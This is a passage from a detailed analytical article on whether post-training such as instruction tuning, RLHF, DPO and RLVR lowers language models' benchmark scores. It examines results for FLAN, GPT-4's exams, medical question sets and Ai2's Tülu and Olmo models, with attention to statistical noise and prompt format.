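When both models get examples in their prompts, the gain on TriviaQA shrinks from 37 points to two, and the gain in English-to-Romanian translation becomes a loss. On SQuAD v2, both models score lower than a model that always abstained would, so the improvement is weak evidence of better reading. The zero-shot score on HellaSwag barely changes, from 57.0% to 56.4%. HellaSwag is one of seven tasks that ask a model to complete a text or work out what a pronoun refers to, and FLAN beats its base model on only three of them.

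Post-training therefore does not necessarily lower a large model's TriviaQA scores. Many of FLAN's training tasks have short answers, which may have kept its answers in a form that scores well on TriviaQA, whereas Anthropic trained its models for conversation.

### Did the small models run out of room?

Wei and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which is that learning roughly 40 tasks might fill a small model's capacity and leave it worse at new tasks. A large model would still have room to learn how to follow instructions in general.

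If training on 40 tasks had hurt an 8B model by filling its capacity, more tasks should make small models even worse. Chung and colleagues at Google found in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022) that small models also improved when trained on many more tasks. Their Flan-T5 models were trained on a collection of 1,836 tasks and, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), range from 80 million parameters, a hundredth the size of the 8B model, to 11 billion.

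The two experiments differ in more than the number of tasks. T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, so an untuned T5 is poorly prepared to answer questions and has more to gain from tuning. The rule for what counts as a new task was also looser. *The Flan Collection* (2023), which describes the enlarged training data, treats MMLU as unseen even though the data includes other question-answering sets. The enlarged data produced better results than the 2021 version on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, which is further evidence that the choice of data matters.

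The small amount of tuning data is also evidence against the explanation that the new tasks fill a small model's capacity. Wei and colleagues tuned their models for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens. An 8B model has more than 30 parameters for each of those tokens, so the new tasks alone would hardly fill it. Tuning could still overwrite old skills in a model with spare capacity.

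Experiments at a single model size provide the most direct evidence that tuning data can decide the outcome. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned Meta's 13B LLaMA model separately on 12 datasets and on mixtures of them. The table shows some of their results. GSM consists of school mathematics problems. TyDiQA tests reading comprehension in 11 languages and is scored in F1. The other scores are percentages.

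| Tuning data | MMLU | GSM | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 |
| Self-instruct (written by GPT-3) | 30.4 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| SuperNI (existing datasets with instructions) | 49.7 | 4.0 | 50.2 |
| Flan V2 (a sample of Google's enlarged data) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 |
| GPT4-Alpaca (answers by GPT-4) | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 |

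On MMLU, the same base model lost 12 points after tuning on one dataset and gained eight after tuning on another, so its capacity can't explain the difference. Some of the other losses look like changes of style. GPT4-Alpaca's answers are about four times as long as SuperNI's, and long answers lose F1 points on tests like TyDiQA. Model size may still affect how much poor data lowers scores, but these results cover only one size, so they can't show whether it does.

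### Newer tests

A 2025 study of newer models also found smaller losses at larger sizes. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 on 12 benchmarks. They counted answers that changed from right to wrong separately from those that changed from wrong to right, because gains can hide losses in an average. Losses were low to moderate and were highest on questions about culture and general knowledge. The models gained most in mathematics. Gains rose with model size according to the paper's results section, but fell according to the summary after it.

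Guessing complicates the count, because a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these accidental losses. On a test with k options, the estimate is

(1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

where a is the accuracy before training and b the accuracy after it. For a four-option test with 60% accuracy both times, this comes to 5.3% of the questions. But the formula assumes that a question the base model had to guess is no harder for the chat model than any other. If the chat model has to guess at it again, it will be wrong three times out of four, and accidental losses will make up 10% of the questions. The correction would then miss 4.7 points of accidental loss. For a pair of models at 80% accuracy it would miss 3.7 points. Some of the apparent advantage of larger models could therefore come from their having to guess less often.

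Harmon and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on a series of tasks and found that forgetting got worse with size, with a drop of about 10% on MMLU. The training differed from that in studies where size helped, and larger models may also have forgotten more because they had more knowledge to lose.

*CLASS-IT* (2025) tested instruction tuning on very small models trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters. Tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained further on a specific task. In zero-shot tests, the tuned models did not consistently beat the untuned ones, although they had seen more data.

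*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports an "alignment tax" that shrinks with size in three families of open models, between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The paper uses the term for how much post-training widens the gap in uncertainty between models' and professional writers' stories, not for lower benchmark scores. Because this measures how predictable the models' writing is, it can't show whether larger models keep more of their knowledge or reading skill.

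## GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested whether RLHF had lowered GPT-4's exam scores. On the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the chat model, which had undergone RLHF, averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not significantly affect it. The averages support this for multiple-choice exams as a group, but the scores on single exams are too noisy to show much. A separate test of the same two models on medical questions found small but fairly consistent losses after RLHF.

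### How the models sat the exams

Most of the exams are American. They include the SAT for college applicants, the GRE and LSAT for graduate and law schools, and 15 Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which high-school students take for college credit. The rest include mathematics and chemistry competitions, practice questions for doctors (MKSAP) and three theory exams for sommeliers.

OpenAI used few-shot prompts that included a written explanation for each solved question. The sample prompt for AP Art History has five solved questions. One is on which period of European art most influenced artists in New Spain, with a paragraph of reasoning before the answer, Baroque. The model then wrote an explanation for a new question and chose a lettered answer.

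The prompt looks like an answer key, which a base model can continue, and the worked explanations give it examples of reasoning before answering. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the two models would respond to a question asked on its own.

The table shows 12 of the 28 results. The changes in the number of right answers are calculated from the published percentages and question counts. The last column shows each change divided by its standard error, calculated as if the two scores were independent.

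| Exam | Questions | Base (%) | Chat (%) | Change in right answers | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0 | 76.7 | −4 | −1.4 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7 | 57.8 | −4 | −0.9 |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9 | 84.1 | −3 | −1.0 |
| AP Art History | 80 | 72.5 | 66.2 | −5 | −0.9 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4 | 86.2 | −3 | −0.9 |
| MKSAP (medicine) | 1,080 | 77.9 | 74.7 | −34 | −1.7 |
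| Advanced Sommelier | 385 | 74.8 | 77.1 | +9 | +0.8 |
| LSAT | 100 | 67.0 | 72.0 | +5 | +0.8 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5 | 67.5 | +4 | +0.9 |
| US chemistry olympiad (local round) | 60 | 51.7 | 63.3 | +7 | +1.3 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 25 | 20.0 | 32.0 | +3 | +1.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3 | 71.7 | +8 | +1.5 |

### How much chance can explain

Scores fell on 15 exams and rose on 13. None of the 28 changes reaches two standard errors, although one or two would be expected to by chance if the scores were independent.

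The seemingly dramatic fall on AP Microeconomics is a difference of four questions, from 27 right answers to 23. Standard errors are unreliable on such a short test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual method tends to make error bars far too small on specialized benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and 24 of these exams have 100 or fewer. An exact calculation avoids this problem. Suppose the chat model missed four questions that the base model got right and gained none, the pattern most suggestive of a real loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would still go the same way one time in eight.

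The average is much more informative. The 28 differences have a mean of +0.3 points and a standard deviation of about 6.8, so the standard error of the mean is 6.8/√28, or about 1.3 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2.3 to +2.9 (the multiplier is 2.05 instead of 1.96 because there are only 28 exams). An average loss as large as plain PPO's 7.5 points on few-shot DROP would be well outside that interval.

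This calculation treats the exams as independent draws from a wider population, and it gives AMC 12, with 25 questions, the same weight as MKSAP, with 1,080. The true interval is probably somewhat wider because the exams aren't fully independent. They include three SAT sections, three sommelier exams and two closely related mathematics competitions. Weighting by question makes little difference to the result. The base model got 2,604 of all 3,338 questions right and the chat model got 2,597, a fall of 0.2 points with an unpaired interval from −2.2 to +1.8.

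An average near zero could also result from real gains in some subjects offsetting real losses in others. If these gains and losses were large, the differences would vary more than chance predicts. If the two models' scores were independent, the choice of questions alone would produce a typical difference of about 7.9 points, more than the 6.8 observed. If their results on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, chance would produce only about 5.6 points, so some of the observed variation could reflect real differences between subjects. OpenAI did not publish the question-by-question results needed to check this.

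### A second set of scores for the same exams

OpenAI also checked how many exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data, and the table for that check gives a second set of chat-model scores. These scores average 76.5% and differ from the first set on 19 of the 28 exams. The AP Microeconomics score is 90.0%, the same as the base model's, so the largest drop in the first comparison does not appear in this one. The AP Art History score is 81.3% instead of the first set's 66.2%, and the GRE Quantitative score is 82.5% instead of 67.5%.

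Much of the difference probably comes from images. OpenAI tested the chat model with and without them, and in the text-only runs it replaced each image with a tag containing a meaningless filename. On the chemistry olympiad, the chat model got 38 of 60 right without images and 36 with them. The score without images matches the one in the comparison with the base model, and the score with images matches the one in the contamination table. The same is true for AMC 10, AMC 12 and GRE Quantitative. The chat model therefore almost certainly had no images in the base comparison. OpenAI does not say whether the base model had them. If it did, the fair comparison would be 73.7% for the base model and 76.5% for the chat model, a gain of nearly three points.

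The two sets of scores also differ on multiple-choice sections without pictures, by one question in AP Psychology, one in AP English Language and two in AP English Literature. The likely cause is random sampling. The model wrote its explanations at a temperature of 0.3, which lets it sometimes choose a less probable token, so a second run can produce a different explanation and a different answer. OpenAI ran each final exam once. Miller recommends collecting several answers per question and averaging their scores. In his worked example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, collecting a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the overall score by a third.

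The method of extracting answers also varied. For most exams, OpenAI took the letter directly from the model's explanation, but for nine of the text-only sections it had the model choose a letter in a separate step. OpenAI attributed the difference to a code mismatch it discovered afterwards, and believed the effect was minimal. Those nine sections include three of the four largest gains (AP Chemistry, the chemistry olympiad and GRE Quantitative) but also the falls on SAT Writing and SAT Math, which makes a consistent bias less likely. OpenAI doesn't specify which method it used for the base model.

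### An argument about calculus

Readers have still drawn conclusions from single exams. *llms are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong about work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reports that GPT-4 did better on some tasks when it wrote irrelevant text, such as "a b c d e", before its answer. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit. One commenter suggested that RLHF might be suppressing GPT-4's mathematical ability and that strange text made the model behave more like its pretrained version. Another commenter cited the nine-point fall on AP Calculus BC, and the first commenter replied that this made the explanation more plausible.

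The calculus score is very weak evidence of a loss. The base model got 30 of 45 questions right and the chat model 26, or 25 in the second set of scores. On a 45-question exam, a fall would have to be about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance in an unpaired comparison. The chat model also scored higher than the base model on GRE Quantitative and AMC 12, and anyone who cites calculus as a loss should count those gains too. Across SAT Math, GRE Quantitative, AP Calculus BC, AP Statistics, AMC 10 and AMC 12, each model got 142 of 233 questions right, though chance could still hide a difference of several percentage points.

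The benefit from filler text is also not peculiar to GPT-4. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that many newer models improve on mathematics with it. With filler text, for example, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 went from 45% to 51% on a set of competition problems that it had to answer without reasoning first. These newer models have also had post-training, so the finding doesn't rule out that post-training contributes to the benefit.

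### Written answers and unchecked data

OpenAI left the exams' free-response sections out of the comparison. It said its prompts there probably favoured a model that can follow instructions, which would make a fair test difficult. But InstructGPT had lost the most on written answers, so the multiple-choice results can't show whether GPT-4 avoided those losses.

The report gives GPT-4's scores on DROP (80.9 F1), HellaSwag (95.3%) and MMLU (86.4%) for the base model only, so they don't show whether post-training lowered performance. A year earlier, OpenAI had singled out regressions on four benchmarks, including DROP and HellaSwag. It does report that post-training greatly improved GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA and worsened its calibration.

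Leaked exam questions also make the comparison uncertain. OpenAI found that many questions on some exams overlapped with the pretraining data, including 39% of the LSAT questions and 64% of the multiple-choice questions in AP US History. Both models had the same pretraining, so this overlap doesn't obviously favour either. Exam questions in the RLHF data would favour the chat model and could conceal a loss. OpenAI thought the RLHF data was unlikely to contain them because it is so much smaller than the pretraining data, but did not check.

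The report also doesn't describe the RLHF method in enough detail to explain the result. Because OpenAI withheld these details, outsiders can't tell whether it mixed in pretraining text, as in PPO-ptx, or whether a larger model didn't need this. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) notes that the exam datasets are unavailable, which makes the report's results hard to replicate.

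### Medical questions

The evidence of a real loss is strongest for MKSAP. Its fall of 34 questions is 1.7 standard errors if the two scores are independent, but scores from a base model and its chat version are almost certainly correlated. Miller gives the paired standard error as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. Any ρ above about 0.23 would put the fall past the usual threshold of 1.96, and a ρ of 0.5 would make it 2.4 standard errors. But MKSAP is the most extreme of 28 results, so passing that threshold would not be convincing on its own.

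A larger test supports the same conclusion. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares the released GPT-4 with its base model on practice material for the US medical licensing exam (USMLE) and on several public sets of medical questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the largest sets. The USMLE figures are averages across the exam's three steps, weighted by number of questions.

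| Test | Questions | Base, few-shot | Chat, few-shot | Base, zero-shot | Chat, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE self-assessments | 2,173 | 88.36 | 86.65 | 87.30 | 83.76 |
| MedQA, United States (five options) | 1,273 | 82.25 | 78.63 | 81.38 | 74.71 |
| MedQA, mainland China | 3,426 | 78.63 | 75.31 | 74.34 | 71.07 |
| MedQA, Taiwan | 1,413 | 87.47 | 84.57 | 85.14 | 82.17 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 4,183 | 73.66 | 72.36 | 73.42 | 69.52 |

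The paper reports 18 pairs of scores, some of them on overlapping questions. With five examples in the prompt, the chat model scored lower in 16 pairs, tied in one and scored higher in one. With no examples, it scored lower in all 18. The average fall is 2.5 points with five examples and 3.7 with none, a little less than the "3-5%" the paper gives. Several falls are too large to be due to chance. The loss on the Chinese questions with five examples and the loss on the USMLE material with none are each 3.3 standard errors, even in an unpaired comparison.

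Zero-shot testing usually favours the chat model, but here the testers raised the probability of the valid letters so that each model replied with a single letter. This removed the base model's usual handicap and may have disadvantaged the chat model, as first-token scoring did with the small Google and Meta models. The effect may be modest for GPT-4. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* also reports that step-by-step reasoning did not improve the chat model's score on a USMLE sample exam, though it describes only one basic version of this method.

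The format can't explain the chat model's lower score on MKSAP, a medical exam, because both models wrote explanations before answering. A general loss of memorized facts doesn't fit the results either, since the chat model answered 23 more of the 979 sommelier questions correctly than the base model did. Post-training may have affected medicine more than other subjects. OpenAI trained the chat model to treat requests for medical advice as sensitive, and that training could plausibly have changed its answers to exam questions about patients. Nobody has tested this by training GPT-4 with and without the safety data.

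## What later technical reports show

OpenAI's table for GPT-4 compares only a base model with a finished chat model, so readers can't trace a change in score to one part of the training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has since published scores for its chat models after each stage of training. Scores fall sharply on questions in languages other than English and less on recall of obscure facts. Scores in mathematics and on MMLU mostly rise.

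Ai2 also trains its recent models with a different kind of reinforcement learning than InstructGPT's. After instruction tuning (SFT) and DPO, the last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model gets a reward when a program confirms that its answer is right, for instance by checking the final number against an answer key.

### A large loss in other languages

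*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Tülu 2, a set of chat models that Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 2 base models. Ai2 tuned the base models on 326,154 examples (SFT), then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a public collection of preferred and rejected answers. It ran the same benchmarks on the base, SFT and DPO models.

The largest losses were on TyDiQA, a reading comprehension test in 11 languages. The prompt contained one solved example and a passage with the answer in it. These are the F1 scores, with Meta's own chat models in the last column.

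| Size | Llama 2 base | Tülu 2 after SFT | Tülu 2 after DPO | Meta's Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.2 | 46.4 | 44.5 | 22.7 |
| 13B | 56.5 | 53.2 | 39.7 | 32.1 |
| 70B | 62.6 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 44.4 |

At 70B, SFT lowered the score by 9 points and DPO by another 18. The same model improved on MMLU, from 64.5% to 67.8%, and on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, from 55.5% to 71.5%. Meta's 70B chat model lost 18 points on TyDiQA, 17 on BIG-Bench Hard and almost 4 on MMLU, though Ai2 chose the prompts, which may suit its own models better.

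The drop after DPO also appeared in a model with different pretraining. *OLMo* (2024), Ai2's report on its own 7B base model, gives a TyDiQA score of 32.3 for the base model, 35.2 after SFT on the Tülu 2 data and 21.7 after DPO on UltraFeedback.

Ivison and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data, which is mostly English. They suggest that DPO on English answers makes output in other languages even less like the data the model was trained on, and that adding multilingual data could help.

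Because F1 penalizes extra words, longer answers could also lower the score without any loss of language skill. On a separate test of open-ended requests, DPO made answers 15% longer at 7B, 37% longer at 13B and 40% longer at 70B. The TyDiQA losses from DPO also grew with model size, from 1.9 points at 7B to 13.5 at 13B and 17.8 at 70B, but three model sizes are too few to establish whether longer answers caused them.

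The loss from SFT depended on the data and the training method. After tuning on Ai2's older mixture, which contained more short-answer academic tasks, the 7B and 13B models scored slightly higher on TyDiQA than their base models. Tuning the 7B model only on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, lowered its score to 24.0. QLoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, lowered the 70B model's TyDiQA score by less than 2 points, compared with 9 for full tuning. But the QLoRA version was a worse assistant as measured by AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. It won 78.6% of comparisons, compared with 86.6% for the fully tuned version.

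Ivison and colleagues claim in their main findings that DPO improved open-ended answers without degrading the models' capabilities, but in their results section they report a significant drop in multilingual ability. At 70B, this drop lowered the average over all benchmarks from 73.8 to 72.1, even though a gain on AlpacaEval offset about half of it.

Ai2 later followed its own advice about multilingual data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists 100,000 multilingual prompts in the SFT data for the next generation of models and about 32,000 in the DPO pool. But neither of its two test suites includes a multilingual benchmark, so the scores can't show whether the extra data prevented the loss.

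### Two MMLU scores that cannot be subtracted

For its newer models, Ai2 uses one test suite for base models and another for chat models. Subtracting a score in one suite from a score in the other can show a loss or gain that isn't real.

For OLMo 2, a later family of Ai2 models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports base-model MMLU scores of 63.7% at 7B and 74.9% at 32B. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 61.6% and 77.1% for the chat models. Post-training seems to have lowered the small model's score by about two points and raised the large model's by about two. But the test conditions differed. The chat models were given no solved examples, wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, and were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while the base scores come from a suite for models that only continue text.

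Such differences in method can move a score by more than two points. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, a chat model that can answer with or without a long passage of reasoning first, scored 88.8% on MMLU with the reasoning and 85.8% without it in Ai2's chat suite. The apparent effect of post-training nearly vanished when outside researchers asked OLMo 2 models the same bare questions at every stage. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 56% for the base model, 56% after SFT, 58% after DPO and 57% for the final model, on a sample of 1,140 questions.

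In mathematics the effect of the prompt can be much larger. Lambert and colleagues tested chat models on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of questions in 56 categories, with two kinds of prompt. One used solved examples in a format adapted from base-model tests, and the other explained the task and asked for written reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 21.2% with the first prompt and 54.7% with the second, but the score of a Llama 3.1 model tuned on the Tülu 2 data fell from 21.7% to 13.6%.

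### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. For DPO, Ai2 had the SFT model and other models answer the same prompts and used a language model to judge which answers were better. For RLVR, Ai2 used problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH (a collection of competition problems), along with instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

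Each cell below lists the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. PopQA tests recall of facts about obscure people, places and works. DROP scores are F1 and the rest are percentages.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 61.3 → 62.5 → 62.6 | 77.2 → 74.1 → 74.3 | – |
| PopQA | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
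| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 → 56.1 → 55.0 | 55.7 → 67.9 → 67.6 | – |

The prompts for MMLU and PopQA changed at 405B, so these scores are comparable within a cell but not always between sizes.

DPO caused most of the changes. It raised TruthfulQA by 9 points at 8B and 12 at 70B, and it raised MMLU at every size. At 70B, it lowered DROP by 3.1 points and PopQA by 2.3, with no similar fall at 8B. The DROP loss may be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is again about two points after Miller's correction.

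The fall in MATH after DPO at 405B may partly reflect how the model formatted its answers. Lambert and colleagues looked for the final answer in three ways, because models often ignored the format shown in the examples. Using all three instead of one sometimes raised a MATH score by up to 10 points.

RLVR mostly helped in mathematics, which it trained directly. It changed no 70B score in the table by more than 0.7 points, probably because it hardly changed the model. The KL divergence from the starting model stayed well below 1 throughout the 70B run. When Ai2 weakened the KL penalty in trial runs and let models change more, their average scores typically fell. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other tests. Ai2 released an earlier checkpoint, chosen for its scores on MATH and IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions. This choice partly explains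 why the side effects in the table are small.

The table begins after SFT, so it can't show whether SFT lowered scores. Ai2's base-model suite allows a rough check on DROP, where the Llama 3.1 base models scored 59.5 at 8B and 78.3 at 70B, close to Tülu 3's scores after SFT. Ai2 also ran the Tülu 3 DROP test without a chat format, as one would for a base model. Scores from the two setups may still differ by a few points, but a loss as large as InstructGPT's 12 points on zero-shot DROP is unlikely.

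Other DPO runs provide more evidence for the gain in TruthfulQA than for the gain in MMLU. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied DPO to the SFT version of OLMo 2 7B with five existing preference datasets. MMLU changed by half a point or less each time, while TruthfulQA rose by about 1.5 to 7 points. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) followed the Tülu 3 recipe with a different base model. In few-shot tests, DPO lowered the model's MMLU score from 60.6% to 58.4% and raised its HellaSwag score from 83.4% to 87.2%.

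Gains on TruthfulQA should also be checked for leaked questions. Ivison and colleagues found that UltraFeedback contains TruthfulQA prompts and left that benchmark out of their DPO comparisons. Before using UltraFeedback for Tülu 3, Ai2 removed prompts that overlapped with its tests.

### A chat model trained further

One comparison in the Tülu 3 report shows a much larger loss. Nvidia made its Nemotron 70B model by further training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's finished chat model. Ai2 tested both models with the same prompts.

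| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Nemotron 70B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 46.4 | 36.4 |
| DROP | 77.0 | 68.8 |
| GSM8K | 93.7 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.8 | 62.6 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 83.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.4 | 66.1 |

The extra training doubled the score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers, but lowered scores by 8 to 10 points on three tests with short reference answers. Lambert and colleagues explain that many of the lowest scores in their tables come from models that ignored the format of the solved examples or repeated themselves. Nemotron may therefore have kept more of its knowledge than the PopQA score suggests.

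Formatting problems almost certainly explain another odd result. Qwen2.5 72B Instruct scored 34.2 on DROP, 20 points below the 7B model of the same family. A model ten times as large is unlikely to be so much worse at reading.

### Fact recall in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is Ai2's next model family, with 7B and 32B base models. Ai2 trained two kinds of chat model from them: Think models, which write long reasoning before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. The cells again show the scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

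| Benchmark | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |
| MMLU | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 |
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |

In all four models, PopQA rose by about four to five points with DPO, then fell by one to seven points with reinforcement learning. Two models ended below their SFT scores. Random sampling of answers can't account for these changes, because PopQA scores had an average standard deviation of only 0.16 points when Ai2 ran its tests three times on each of 14 models. The tables don't include repeated training runs, but four separately trained models showed the same rise and fall, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

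The training data may explain why DPO helped. For the Think models, Ai2 took the preferred answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. The small model presumably gets far more facts wrong, so training a model to prefer the large model's answers would also train it to prefer correct facts. Ettinger and colleagues found that the contrast between the two answers was essential, since further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made their model worse.

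Reinforcement learning put less emphasis on recalling facts. The roughly 100,000 prompts for the Think models covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat. A language model judged the chat answers, but no part of the reward specifically targeted the recall of obscure facts. Ai2 found that narrow rewards can lower scores on other benchmarks. When it trained a model only to follow precise instructions, the model's instruction score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Mixing the four kinds of prompt avoided this.

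After the first release, Ai2 continued reinforcement learning on the 32B Think model from 750 steps to 2,300 and called the result Olmo 3.1. Its PopQA score fell from 31.9% to 30.9%, six points below its level after DPO, while its score on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 72.5% to 78.1%. Ettinger and colleagues describe most benchmarks outside mathematics, reasoning and instruction following as largely unchanged after the longer run, except for a five-point drop on AlpacaEval. That is fair for the extra steps alone, but it omits the larger PopQA loss in the first 750.

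A change in answering style may account for part of the fall in PopQA scores. In three of the four models, AlpacaEval and PopQA scores both rose with DPO and fell with reinforcement learning. The exception, Think 7B, also had the smallest PopQA loss. If reinforcement learning made answers shorter or more cautious, a model might name fewer candidate answers and match the reference less often, even if it still had the fact stored. Qwen3 32B's PopQA score fell from 30.7% to 25.9% when Ai2 turned its reasoning off, so the benchmark depends on how a model answers as well as on what it has stored.

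### How the developers' choices affect the scores

Ai2 has an interest in showing that each stage of its recipe helps, and it made several choices that favour good scores. For Tülu 3 70B, it ran SFT with three random seeds, which gave averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and built on the best. That 2.6-point spread is large compared with some of the later losses. Picking the best run also makes a later fall a little more likely, since part of its lead may be luck.

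The report also gives two values for the 8B model's MMLU score after SFT, 65.9% and 62.1%, so DPO raised MMLU by either 2.8 or 6.6 points, depending on the table.

To avoid overstating their gains, Lambert and colleagues divided their tests into a development suite, which guided their choices, and an unseen suite, whose scores they didn't look at while building the models. On average, the gains carried over to the unseen suite. From SFT to the final model, the 8B model's average rose by 3.9 points on the development tests and 2.5 on the unseen ones, while the 70B model's rose by 2.6 and 3.4.

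The gains in mathematics carried over poorly to the unseen test. The 70B model improved from 53.7% to 63.0% on MATH but only from 49.7% to 49.8% on DeepMind Mathematics, the unseen test. Lambert and colleagues suspect that formatting was the main cause. Their models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, the typesetting language that MATH uses, even where the question didn't call for it. This sometimes disrupted the reasoning and made the scoring program miss the answer. The unseen test may understate how much mathematics the models learned, or MATH may overstate it.

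The choice of benchmarks matters more for regressions than any of this, because a loss on an omitted test goes unmeasured. Ai2's suite for the Olmo 3 base models includes DROP, SQuAD and Natural Questions, on which the 32B model scored 80.9, 94.5 and 49.0. The main suite for the chat models omits all three, as well as TruthfulQA and any multilingual test. Ettinger and colleagues say they removed saturated or noisy benchmarks from their earlier chat suite. SQuAD may well be saturated at 94.5, but DROP and Natural Questions still leave room for a chat model to do worse, and DROP was one of the benchmarks on which InstructGPT lost the most.

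Some factual tests now measure searching instead of memory. The main results for Olmo 3 Instruct list SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, under tool use, where the model can search the web. The 7B model scored 79.3% on SimpleQA and 14.1% on PopQA, which it had to answer from memory. A loss of stored facts may matter little to a user whose assistant can search, but the SimpleQA score is almost useless for measuring whether post-training caused such a loss.

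### Base models that are already partly trained as assistants

The base models used for comparison have also changed. Late in pretraining, Ai2 prepared Olmo 3 for post-training by adding 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, programming, question answering, instructions and written-out reasoning. This raised the 7B base model's average on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8 before any chat training.

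A base model of this kind has already learned some of what InstructGPT learned only in post-training, including how to respond to a question, so it should be at less of a disadvantage in zero-shot tests than GPT-3 was. But if the added data weakens some other skill, comparing the base and chat models won't show that loss, because it happened before the base model was finished. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the added data would show it, and Ai2 has released its intermediate checkpoints.

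### Who can still make the comparison

Outsiders can repeat a stage-by-stage test only if the developer releases the model from each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied six open base models from four developers and found such releases for three of the models: OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, which comes from Swiss public research institutions. For the other three, which include Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the study could compare only the base model with the final chat model. Outsiders cannot make even that comparison for Qwen3 32B, because Alibaba has not released its base model.

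In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) put reinforcement learning before DPO, the reverse of Ai2's order. Their 8B model goes through SFT, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, DPO and a final stage based on a published charter of values, and they have released a checkpoint for each stage. Running PopQA on these checkpoints would help show whether reinforcement learning lowers fact recall in general or only when it follows a DPO stage that raised it. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares Olmo 3 7B with a model that has a different internal design at each of three post-training stages.

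Only the developer of a closed model can compare its scores before and after tuning. Ai2 could include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in its Tülu 3 tables only as finished products, because the interfaces open to outsiders don't offer the base versions. A high score for a closed chat model therefore doesn't show whether its base model would have scored higher. Ai2 also couldn't rule out that the developers of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku had trained them on the test questions.

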